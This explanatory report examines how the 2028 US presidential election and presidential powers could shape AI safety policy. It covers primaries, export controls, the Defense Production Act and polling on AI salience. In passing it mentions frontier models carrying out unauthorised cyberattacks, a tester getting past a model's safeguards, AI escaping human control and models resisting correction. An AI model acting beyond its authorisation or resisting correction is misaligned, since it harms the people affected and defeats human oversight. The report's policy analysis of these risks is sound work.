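# Can Presidential Elections Shape AI Governance? Electoral Strategy for AI Safety Advocates

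## What do AI safety advocates hope to gain from a presidential election?

The United States will elect its next president on 7 November 2028, and the winner will take office on 20 January 2029. AI safety advocates, a fairly small group, hope to influence that choice. Many of them expect AI systems to become far more powerful before the next presidential term ends in January 2033, and they believe a president who took the dangers seriously could make companies build those systems more carefully or more slowly. Seth Herd (2026) writes in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* that when friends ask what they can do about AI, he tells them to elect a next president, from either party, who shares his concerns. Some advocates say this election may be among the last that can shape how governments handle AI.

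AI safety advocates are people and groups who want public policy to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. These harms include AI-assisted biological weapons, large-scale hacking and loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. By December 2026, the Associated Press was reporting in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) that frontier models, the most capable systems available, had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, raising concern that AI might one day escape human control.

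The advocates are a varied group. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, and Public First Action, a network that spends money on elections and has backed both Republicans and Democrats. McHugh reports in *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president* that many of the donors now urging Carson to run are effective altruists. Effective altruism is a philosophical movement that uses research to work out how to do the most good, and some of its adherents grew rich through early work in AI. ControlAI, a campaign group, lobbies legislators. Others, like Herd, argue their case on internet forums.

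Other critics of AI share only some of safety advocates' concerns. Many Americans object to AI because of data centres being built near their homes, or because they expect it to take their jobs. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wants to tax leading AI companies to pay for retraining and more generous unemployment benefits, as NBC Palm Springs reported in *Democrats Begin Shaping AI Policies Ahead of 2028 Presidential Race* (2026). Safety advocates might well support that, but it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

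### What they ask of government

AI governance means the laws, executive actions, standards, institutions and agreements that constrain how people build and use AI. Advocates want measures ranging from paperwork requirements to a complete halt to AI development.

The mildest measures are mandatory testing and incident reporting. A testing rule requires a company to check, or let outsiders check, whether a new model can do things like help someone make a pathogen. A reporting rule requires it to tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. California already has a reporting law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025. According to a commenter on Herd's post, it requires developers of very large models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. The maximum penalty is $1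 million per violation, a small sum for companies of that size.

Licensing is a bigger step because it moves the decision to release a model from the company to the government. Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, has called for a federal agency like the ones that oversee nuclear power and aeroplanes, with criminal penalties for releasing an uncertified model. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about the industry, and *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026) judges that Khanna went perhaps furthest of the possible contenders who responded.

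A more ambitious goal is government power to slow or halt AI development. Some advocates want to use that power soon, while others want the government to hold it in reserve and would accept good tests and honest reporting for now. A narrower proposal would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities without human supervision. According to Fakti's *Democrats prepare an artificial intelligence plan*, ControlAI's director, Connor Leahy, says that interest in such a ban has risen sharply in Congress, though as a campaigner he has good reason to say so. Support for government power to restrict development also comes from outside campaign groups. A California state advisory committee has recommended safety testing, independent monitoring and incident reporting, and wants state officials to have authority to limit the development of systems that could pose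 catastrophic risks.

Finally, advocates hope for an international agreement. If only American companies slowed down, developers elsewhere, especially in China, could carry on. Advocates therefore tend to call for domestic limits alongside a treaty or a smaller deal between the US and China. Herd considers a negotiated mutual slowdown "quite plausible". Many people in government disagree, and fear of losing to China is the objection advocates hear most often.

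### From the midterms to the inauguration

Donald Trump remains president until January 2029, but Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections and take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Trump cannot run again because the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and no sitting or former president is seeking the Democratic nomination. That makes 2028 the first election since 2016 with wide-open contests for both parties' nominations, as the Los Angeles Times explained in *When will the 2028 presidential race heat up?* (2026).

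The open race matters a good deal to advocates because many politicians in each party have yet to decide what to say about AI. A president seeking re-election, by contrast, usually wins the nomination easily and brings a settled record. Joe Biden faced no serious challenger in the 2024 Democratic contest. In this race, no Democrat had declared by late November 2026, and Vice President JD Vance, the most prominent Republican prospect, says he will decide "sometime next year".

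The contest has begun all the same. Political scientists call this stage the invisible primary, when contenders compete for donors, staff, endorsements and attention before the first primary votes. Possible candidates have spent months travelling to the early-voting states, sounding out party leaders and looking for people who have worked on a presidential campaign. In November 2026, supporters of several Democrats set up draft committees, which raise money and organise volunteers for someone who has not yet agreed to run. Candidates usually announce formally in the spring after the midterms, and debates follow. The Democrats plan twelve debates with at most 20 participants in each, while the Republicans have not yet set out their plans.

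A primary is an election in which voters choose a party's candidate. Some states, including Iowa, hold caucuses instead, which are local party meetings. States vote in sequence over several months, each awarding delegates to the party's national convention, and candidates who do badly in the first few states generally run out of money and drop out. In August 2026, the Democratic National Committee, the party's governing body, chose a new set of six early states, with South Carolina first (DNC, 2026). New Hampshire law requires the state's primary to come before every other state's, and New Hampshire says it will follow that law, so it may also hold an unsanctioned vote. The Republicans kept their four traditional early states, with Iowa first and New Hampshire second, but Nevada now votes third, a place South Carolina long held, and South Carolina votes fourth, according to Frontloading HQ's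 *Iowa Republican caucuses remain at the head of the 2028 presidential primary* (2026).

Early states narrow the field more reliably than they pick the nominee. Biden came fourth in Iowa and fifth in New Hampshire in 2020 and still won the nomination. *Democrats throw some uncertainty into the 2028 primaries* cites this as a reason not to read too much into the order in which states vote.

| When | What happens |
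|---|---|
| Spring 2027 | Usual season for candidates to announce |
| June and July 2027 | First two Democratic debates |
| 22 January to 29 February 2028 | Democratic primaries in South Carolina, Nevada, New Hampshire, New Mexico, Michigan and Virginia, in that order |
| Early March to early June 2028 | Primaries and caucuses in the remaining states |
| 7–10 August 2028 | Democratic convention |
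| 7 November 2028 | General election |
| 19 December 2028 | Electors cast their votes |
| 6 January 2029 | Congress counts the electors' votes |
| 20 January 2029 | Inauguration |

Delegates formally nominate their candidates at the conventions. The Republicans will meet in Houston. By August 2026 the Democrats had narrowed their choice to Boston, Denver and Philadelphia, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Democrats narrow their list of 2028 presidential convention sites* (2026). After the conventions, the two nominees campaign against each other until November.

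Presidential candidates need 270 of the 538 votes in the Electoral College to win. Each state has as many electors as it has members of Congress, and the District of Columbia has three. Every state except Maine and Nebraska gives all its electors to the statewide winner. A few thousand votes in a closely divided state such as Pennsylvania can therefore matter more than a million in a safe one, and a candidate can win the presidency while losing the popular vote, as happened in 2000 and 2016. A nationally popular issue can do little for a nominee if it sways no voters in the half-dozen states that either side might win.

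Federal law lets an individual give a candidate's campaign only a few thousand dollars per election. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It could, for instance, independently buy ten million dollars' worth of advertisements attacking a candidate's rival. AI companies and AI safety groups both funded super PAC spending in 2026. The Democratic Party will require debate participants to publicly denounce super PAC support but admits it cannot prohibit the spending, according to CBS News' *Democrats announce plans for 12 debates starting in June for 2028 race*.

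After the election, the president-elect's team has a little over ten weeks to prepare to take over the government. An incoming president has roughly 4,000 political posts to fill, and more than a thousand of them need the Senate's approval. Few voters follow this transition, but it may matter as much for AI policy as the campaign, since the appointees write the rules and decide which ones to enforce.

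### Four routes from an election to a policy

The most obvious way an election can change AI policy is by changing who becomes president. Two possible contenders, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia and JD Vance, seem very unlikely to run the same AI policy, even if their decisions in office differed from their speeches. Ossoff told a rally in September 2026 that a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs", demand legislation from Congress and lead the world toward an AI treaty, as Colvin (2026) reported in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*. Vance thinks that excessive regulation could give China the advantage and shut small firms out of the market. When the heads of leading AI companies asked for government oversight that same month, he said it felt like a "Trojan horse", a remark that Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates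 stand on AI*, treats as typical of him.

A campaign can also change what the contenders promise, whoever wins. The size of that effect depends largely on salience, which is how much an issue weighs in a voter's choice. A candidate can safely ignore the AI views of someone who wants strict rules but votes on the price of petrol. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, whom many Democrats expect to run, took a more restrictive line on data centres as public opposition to them grew. He has also said that responsible policy could require slowing the development of advanced AI until someone can establish that it is safe. He had not declared a candidacy when he took these positions.

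Staffing is a less visible route. Candidates who expect questions about AI hire people who can answer them, and some of those people follow the winner into government. Herd, replying to a sceptical commenter, argues that even a moderate rise in salience would change "what candidates say and who they hire", and that the hires would then change what the candidates believe. He offers no data for this conjecture about psychology. It is easier to see why government appointments matter. Another commenter on his post recalls that Senator Ossoff pressed the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, a presidential appointee who could act on the request, to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders as a defence against AI-enabled bioweapons.

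Finally, elections show other politicians what they can say without losing their seats. *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reported that the likely Democratic contenders avoided the subject in August 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders was pressing for a pause. A few weeks later, both nominees in Michigan's close Senate race were calling for some form of slowdown, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed for a pause and the Republican Mike Rogers for time to let government catch up. The race was not the only cause, since Rogers spoke up just after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had issued his own public warning. Still, a call for a slowdown is less risky for the next candidate once a Republican and a Democrat have both made one in a contested state. Politicians also learn from defeats. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had championed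 an AI safety bill, lost a congressional primary that summer after AI companies spent millions against him, and some candidates in local races fear that the same will happen to them.

### What the advocates disagree about

Opinions differ on whether the 2028 election is decisive. Herd expects that much of the chance of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, falls in the presidential term that begins in 2029, which would put the winner in charge at the critical moment. McHugh reports that some people in the donor community fear AI could kill or enslave humanity before the election. If progress is slower than either view assumes, the elections of 2032 and 2036 may matter just as much.

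The other disagreement is over whether advocates can affect the election result, or even the candidates' promises. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called AI the number-one issue of 2028 in a personal essay, *Special Edition* (2026), the day after the midterms. The sceptic who answered Herd doubted that AI would decide many primary votes, and described AI safety as one of innumerable niche causes whose supporters all believe that theirs matters most. Herd conceded that AI was not yet salient to many people, but said that advocates should prepare in case it became so.

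Whether a presidential election matters for AI policy is a separate question from whether advocates can influence it. The election could set the course of AI policy for a decade but be decided by inflation, in which case a small movement could not sway it, however well funded. Or advocates could get a promise from every serious contender after the companies had already made the choices that mattered.

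## What can a president do about AI, and how much of it outlasts the term?

Herd argues in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* that a president worried about AI "could easily slow development and force safety measures". He cites a 2026 post, *How the American Executive Could Control AI Companies*, and says a president has many ways to do this without asking Congress or breaking the law. But the Institute for Law & AI surveyed the powers agencies already had in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) and concluded that they could not support a complete system of oversight. A comprehensive licensing programme, for instance, would normally need Congress.

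A president can do a great deal to one AI company for a few weeks, but binding every company for years is much harder. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to take two of the world's most capable models offline within hours, without a vote in Congress. One of them became available to the public again 18 days later.

### Executive orders and the Defense Production Act

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal officials. It needs no vote and can take effect the same day. But a president cannot use one to impose a new duty on private companies unless the Constitution or an act of Congress already gives the president that power. Presidents therefore often use executive orders on AI to tell agencies to study, test or buy something.

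Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), follows this pattern. It instructs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners. This is voluntary, and the order includes an explicit statement that it authorises no mandatory licence. The order addresses only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered for being able to help someone make a pathogen or for resisting correction.

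The Defense Production Act probably gives presidents more power over private companies than any other statute. The Korean War law lets them direct industry for national defence. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on Title VII of the act, which allows the government to collect information. The order told the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models or intended to, as the Institute for Law & AI explains, but it did not require any company to stop building anything.

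The Trump administration threatened much stronger action in February 2026. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the military from using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, most likely Title I, which allows compulsion, unless the company dropped those terms by the end of the week. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates the powers in Title I. The government can certainly require a company to fill government orders first. It can also make companies accept contracts, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities", as it did when it rationed copper and aluminium during the Korean War. Courts have hardly tested these broader powers.

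A president who wanted to slow AI might try to ration computing capacity in the same way. No president has tried, and the legal argument would be difficult. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear words from Congress before they accept that an agency has vast power. Rozenshtein thinks a demand becomes harder to defend the further it strays from priority access to an existing product. Forcing a company to retrain a model would also raise free-speech questions that no court has settled. But Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth might have changed the company's behaviour with a credible threat alone, without winning in court.

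Congress also controls how long the act lasts. It let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so a president could not use the act to seize an AI company. Most of the remaining powers need periodic renewal, and they lapsed for a time in October and November 2025. Congress then extended them only to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A bill described in the service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would add five years. Trump invoked part of the act again on 22 October to support oil production, according to The Straits Times's *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. A president who takes office in 2029 will have only the powers that Congress has kept in force.

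### Export controls and the Fable letter

Export controls have probably affected AI more than any other presidential instrument. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. Until 2026, officials used this power on AI almost entirely by restricting chips, and they often changed their minds. Trump's Commerce Department blocked Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier restrictions. Trump dropped the ban after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied him personally, according to Phenomenal World (2025).

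On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off every foreign national, in the US or abroad, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

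David Sacks, Trump's former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic, by contrast, said a tester had found a narrow weakness that revealed a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

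The government's legal case depended on what counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as exporting it to that person's country. But an ordinary user of Fable only sends questions to Anthropic's computers and gets answers, without ever receiving the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology, since the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The department could reply that foreign laboratories copy models by asking them huge numbers of questions and training their own systems on the answers, a technique called distillation. But the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests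 that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and public access to Fable returned a week later. Rasser (2026) complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government had no standard way to assess the danger and no milder remedy available.

Other companies responded with caution. On 26 June OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. It received approval for a broad launch in early July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* comes from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that distrusts Trump on most things, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concludes that the administration has created a licensing system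 in practice. The administration finished its "voluntary" framework in August and reportedly chose not to publish it.

This is an awkward precedent for safety advocates. Many of them want a president to be able to delay a dangerous model, but this president did so in secret, under a doubtful reading of the law, to a company he was already fighting. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) expects any system of executive vetting to punish politically disfavoured firms. Days before the letter, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, but he also wanted protection against political favouritism.

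### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a threat from abroad block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Biden used it in August 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and semiconductor companies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* that a president could also use IEEPA and export controls to stop an American AI company from moving overseas. If that is right, companies cannot credibly threaten to leave when a government proposes to regulate them.

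The Supreme Court narrowed the act in February 2026, when it ruled in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that a power to "regulate" importation did not allow Trump to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the words "cannot bear such weight" (quoted in SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*, 2026). Redwood points out that tariffs are taxes, whereas the act has always been for freezing assets and blocking transactions, so the ruling does not directly threaten its use on AI. Still, a president who claimed a sweeping new power over AI from a few general words should expect the same scepticism.

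The act also exempts "informational materials", which might include an AI model's answers, and requires some foreign interest. A president would have little basis for applying it to an American company that trained a model at home, with American money and for American customers.

### Contracts, appointments and the veto

The government can also set conditions on what it buys. In January 2026 Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". This led to a dispute with Anthropic, which the administration then labelled a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal court in California granted it a preliminary injunction, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, treats the episode as part of a wider government effort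 to secure AI for its own use.

Hegseth was using procurement to remove a developer's restrictions, but another president could use it to add restrictions, for instance by buying only from companies that let outsiders test their models. That would apply only to companies that wanted the government's business, though the largest American developers have all sought it.

Appointments matter because many of these powers depend on officials' judgement. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to examine. Commerce Department officials decide whether to send a letter like the one Anthropic received. Presidents can appoint White House advisers such as Sacks without Senate approval, but senior department officials need it.

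The veto is useful mainly for blocking bills. Congress can override it only with two-thirds of both chambers, and has done so for fewer than one in ten regular vetoes. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode him, enacting the National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research. The veto matters most when a president's opponents control Congress, and Trump could use it against any bill to slow AI until he leaves office. Fakti.bg reports that his administration has shown no willingness to halt the industry's development. A president elected in 2028 could also veto bad bills, but would still need Congress to pass good ones.

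### Agreements with companies and with China

Presidents can also ask companies for voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Biden had obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven companies in July 2023, so presidents of both parties have used this method.

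A president has more freedom in diplomacy than in almost any area of domestic policy. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping that same September, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it simply an AI dialogue. The two governments agreed only to talk, far short of the negotiated slowdown that Herd considers plausible. But Trump did not need the Senate's consent, and a later president could go further without it. CEPA, a think tank on relations between the US and Europe, says the Fable letter angered Europeans, whose cooperation any wider agreement would need.

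### What the 2024 election changed

The closest thing to a test of whether a presidential election changes AI policy began on 30 October 2023, when Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, an extremely high threshold at the time, had to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Biden also wanted cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Under these rules, a company could report an alarming result and still release the model.

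The Republicans' 2024 platform promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. This ended the reporting duty. The Commerce Department had not finished the permanent reporting regulation it proposed in September 2024, which would have been somewhat harder to remove. Three days later, Trump signed his own order directing agencies to find and undo anything they had done under Biden's order that might hold back American AI.

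Some of Biden's AI programme survived. His Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology to test advanced models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 but kept the staff testing models. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Federal agencies also kept the chief AI officers that Biden had told them to appoint. Officials found the testing useful, it required little of companies, and the new administration could present it as its own.

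The administration then reversed its policy. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and within three months the administration was deciding when companies could release their models. The Center for American Progress considers Biden's rules small in comparison. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) finds it hard to see a coherent strategy in the administration's actions.

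So the election changed policy immediately, as the winner had promised, but his promise was a poor guide to what he did seventeen months later. That is somewhat reassuring for advocates, because a president hostile to regulation may change course when a danger becomes obvious. But if events can push even such a president toward controlling AI, the case for spending heavily to elect one who already favors regulation is weaker. One election is weak evidence, however, and nobody knows whether Kamala Harris would have handled Mythos earlier or better.

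### The attempt to override state laws

Trump has found it harder to remove rules that other governments made. Displacing state law with federal law, known as preemption, normally takes an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The law firm Lathrop GPM, in *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*, presents the June 2026 order as building on the December one.

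An essay in Lawfare distinguishes this pressure from actual preemption. States may still pass AI laws, but they risk a lawsuit or a loss of funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override the state laws. The states mostly kept legislating anyway, and Quartz (2026) lists California, New York, Illinois and Minnesota among those that advanced or enacted requirements.

A president who liked the state laws could disband the task force on the first day. But if Congress replaced those laws with a weak national standard, a sympathetic president could not restore them by executive order, and advocates would need a new statute.

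### What survives a change of president

Many executive orders last for decades because nobody objects to them or because they do routine, useful work. Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), which studied orders going back to the 1930s, found that presidents are more likely to revoke those of ideologically distant predecessors. Contested orders can be revoked and restored with each change of party. Since the 1980s, every Democratic president has lifted a ban on funding foreign groups that promote abortion, and every Republican president has restored it. In his first two days back in office, Trump revoked not only 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda but also an anti-discrimination order for federal contractors that had stood since Lyndon Johnson signed it in 1965.

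An AI safety order from a president elected in 2028 would therefore be fairly secure until January 2033, unless a court struck it down or the president lost interest. After that, its survival would depend on who won the 2032 election. Other forms of policy differ in how hard they are to create and to undo.

| Form | To create it | To undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president's signature | A later president's signature |
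| Regulation | Authority from a statute and, usually, public notice and comment | Usually the same procedure again; Congress can cancel a recent rule by simple majorities if the president agrees |
| Statute | Majorities in both chambers, usually with 60 senators willing to end debate, and the president's signature | The same, or a court ruling |
| Agency created by statute | The same as a statute | A new statute, though presidents can change its leaders and Congress can starve it of money |
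| Executive agreement with another country | The president's decision | A later president's decision |
| Treaty | The consent of two-thirds of the senators voting | In practice, presidents have withdrawn on their own |

The 60-vote requirement comes from the filibuster, which lets opponents keep most bills from a final vote unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate. Nominations and certain budget bills need only a simple majority, which is why the moratorium's supporters tried to put it in a budget bill. A majority of senators could abolish the filibuster, but neither party has yet been willing to do so for ordinary legislation. A president whose party held 53 seats would therefore need seven senators from the other side to pass an AI licensing law. The filibuster would also make that law hard to repeal for a hostile successor whose party held 53 seats.

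Even a statute may not have a lasting effect, because Congress can give it an expiry date, as it did with the Defense Production Act, or fail to fund the agency that enforces it. The federal testing centre is especially vulnerable because the Commerce Department created it and could close it. The centre also relies on the money Congress gives its parent institute, and a separate Lawfare article urges Congress to appropriate more.

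Treaties may disappoint advocates most. They need more votes in the Senate than a statute does, yet George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty without asking the Senate. A treaty on AI would probably last only if Congress also put its limits into domestic law, or if both countries still believed they were safer in it.

### Does acting by order make legislation harder?

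Some advocates regret the Biden order. They think safety groups tied a fairly neutral subject to one party by taking technical proposals to the administration that happened to be in power and getting some of them adopted. Republicans then promised to repeal the order because it was Biden's. Legislators also resent people who go around them, and advocates would later need those legislators' votes. These advocates think the order did too little to restrain companies to be worth the political damage.

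Defenders of Biden's order say Congress was not going to pass anything soon, so waiting had drawbacks too. The order made it normal for companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and tell the government what they found. Its defenders also doubt that Republican hostility ran deep, and think much of it came from a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject whatever Biden had done. Their view is supported by what happened in 2026, when an administration that had campaigned against the order asked companies for early access to their models.

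Two other AI orders led to legislation. Trump ordered a national AI research initiative in February 2019, and the National AI Initiative Act put much of it into law less than two years later. Biden's restrictions on investment in Chinese technology survived the change of president, and Congress included a version of them in the defence authorization act for 2026. Both orders had support in each party from the start and were about competing with other countries. Neither required American developers to slow down. They show that an order can lead to a law, but an order limiting what American companies may build would face much stronger opposition.

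The Fable letter may push Congress in the same direction, though in a less friendly way. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington intends to switch models on and off, Congress will have to set standards and a process for doing so. The Center for American Progress proposes giving presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Bills that legislators could work with include the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, also notes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan.

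Any of them would be hard to pass as a separate bill. Both of the earlier orders became law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists the 2027 version among the business waiting for Congress after the midterms. A president elected in 2028 could try to add them to four such bills, and would need allies on the committees that write them.

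## Do voters care enough about AI to change their votes?

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, polled 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", 8% chose "too slow", and about a quarter thought the pace was right. "Too fast" was the answer of 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70% of adults under 30 gave that answer, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. Young Americans vote less often than older ones, so the most worried age group has less influence on an election than on a poll of all adults.

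Most voters have favored caution on AI for several years. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* described a 2023 poll of 1,001 voters in which 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten chose careful development over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Yet McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash* calls AI a "total nonfactor" in the 2024 presidential election. Politicians could ignore the majority because hardly anyone in it based their vote on AI.

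Voters can have concerns about AI without treating it as a priority. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. About half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last when they ranked 13 issues by how much they cared. The poll was for a new organisation that Alex Bores launched after losing his primary. He would presumably have preferred a higher ranking, which makes the result more believable.

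Even a voter who cares a lot about AI may not switch candidates over it. They may think the candidates are equally bad on the issue (39% of adults told AP-NORC they trusted neither party on AI), or they may already support the one with the better AI policy.

### Four ways to ask the question

Published figures for the salience of AI run from about 1% to 56%. Most of that gap comes from how pollsters ask.

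An open question is the hardest test of whether voters care about an issue, because they have to think of it themselves. In July 2026 the Pew Research Center asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted local congressional candidates to talk about. The economy got 29%, government ethics 9% and immigration 7%, according to Construction Reporter's *Economic Issues Dominate All Others as the Mid-Term Elections Near*. Only 4% named Trump, who had dominated American politics for a decade, so a low score on an open question does not mean that voters are indifferent. Gallup has long asked people to name the country's most important problem, and McGuire noted in 2026 that AI did not appear on the latest list of answers.

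Some pollsters offer a list of issues but still allow only one answer. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, did this in its *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), which polled 1,500 likely voters in closely fought congressional districts between 5 and 14 May. AI was the top priority for 1% of them, the same share as housing and just below the conflict with Iran, at 2%. Navigator had not offered AI as an answer in its four earlier rounds.

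Issues get much larger shares when people can pick several. Navigator's national surveys let voters choose five, and in December 2025 the leading issue reached 57% (Navigator Research, 2025). That same month, AP-NORC let adults name up to five priorities for the government in their own words, and 44% named immigration (AP-NORC, *2026*, 2025), compared with 7% in Pew's single-answer question seven months later. The AP-NORC and Pew polls differ in other ways, but the four extra answers probably explain much of the difference.

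A third approach is to read out one issue at a time and ask how important it is. Respondents can call everything important, and most do. Gallup (2018) found that majorities of registered voters rated 11 of 12 issues extremely or very important to their vote before the 2018 midterms. On the same scale in September 2024, the economy got 90%, democracy 85% and terrorism 83% (Gallup, 2024). Pew asked a similar question about economic worries in a July 2026 survey of 3,554 adults. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, compared with 56% for petrol prices and 44% for people being unable to find work. Publishing only these ratings could make AI look like a bigger issue than unemployment.

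Finally, exit pollsters ask voters how much a named issue mattered to them. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in NBC's November 2026 exit poll, 23% of voters considered data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% considered them a "major" factor, for a total of 56%. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the same 56% as voters who were moved by "AI and data centers", a broader claim. Someone who objects only to the noise from a nearby data centre might agree with either version.

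One electorate can produce all of these results. Imagine 1,000 voters whose views of AI fall into five groups. The numbers are invented.

| Voters | How they see AI | Name it unprompted as the top issue | Pick it among five | Rate it very important | Call it a crucial or major factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Their top issue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 170 | One of several priorities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
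| 250 | Important when someone brings it up | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 110 | One reason among many for their vote | No | No | No | Yes |
| 440 | Little or no concern | No | No | No | No |
| **Total** | | **3%** | **20%** | **45%** | **56%** |

The voters in this example hold the same views when they answer both questions. An advocate could truthfully say that most of them based their choice partly on AI, and a sceptic could truthfully reply that 97% of them rank another issue first.

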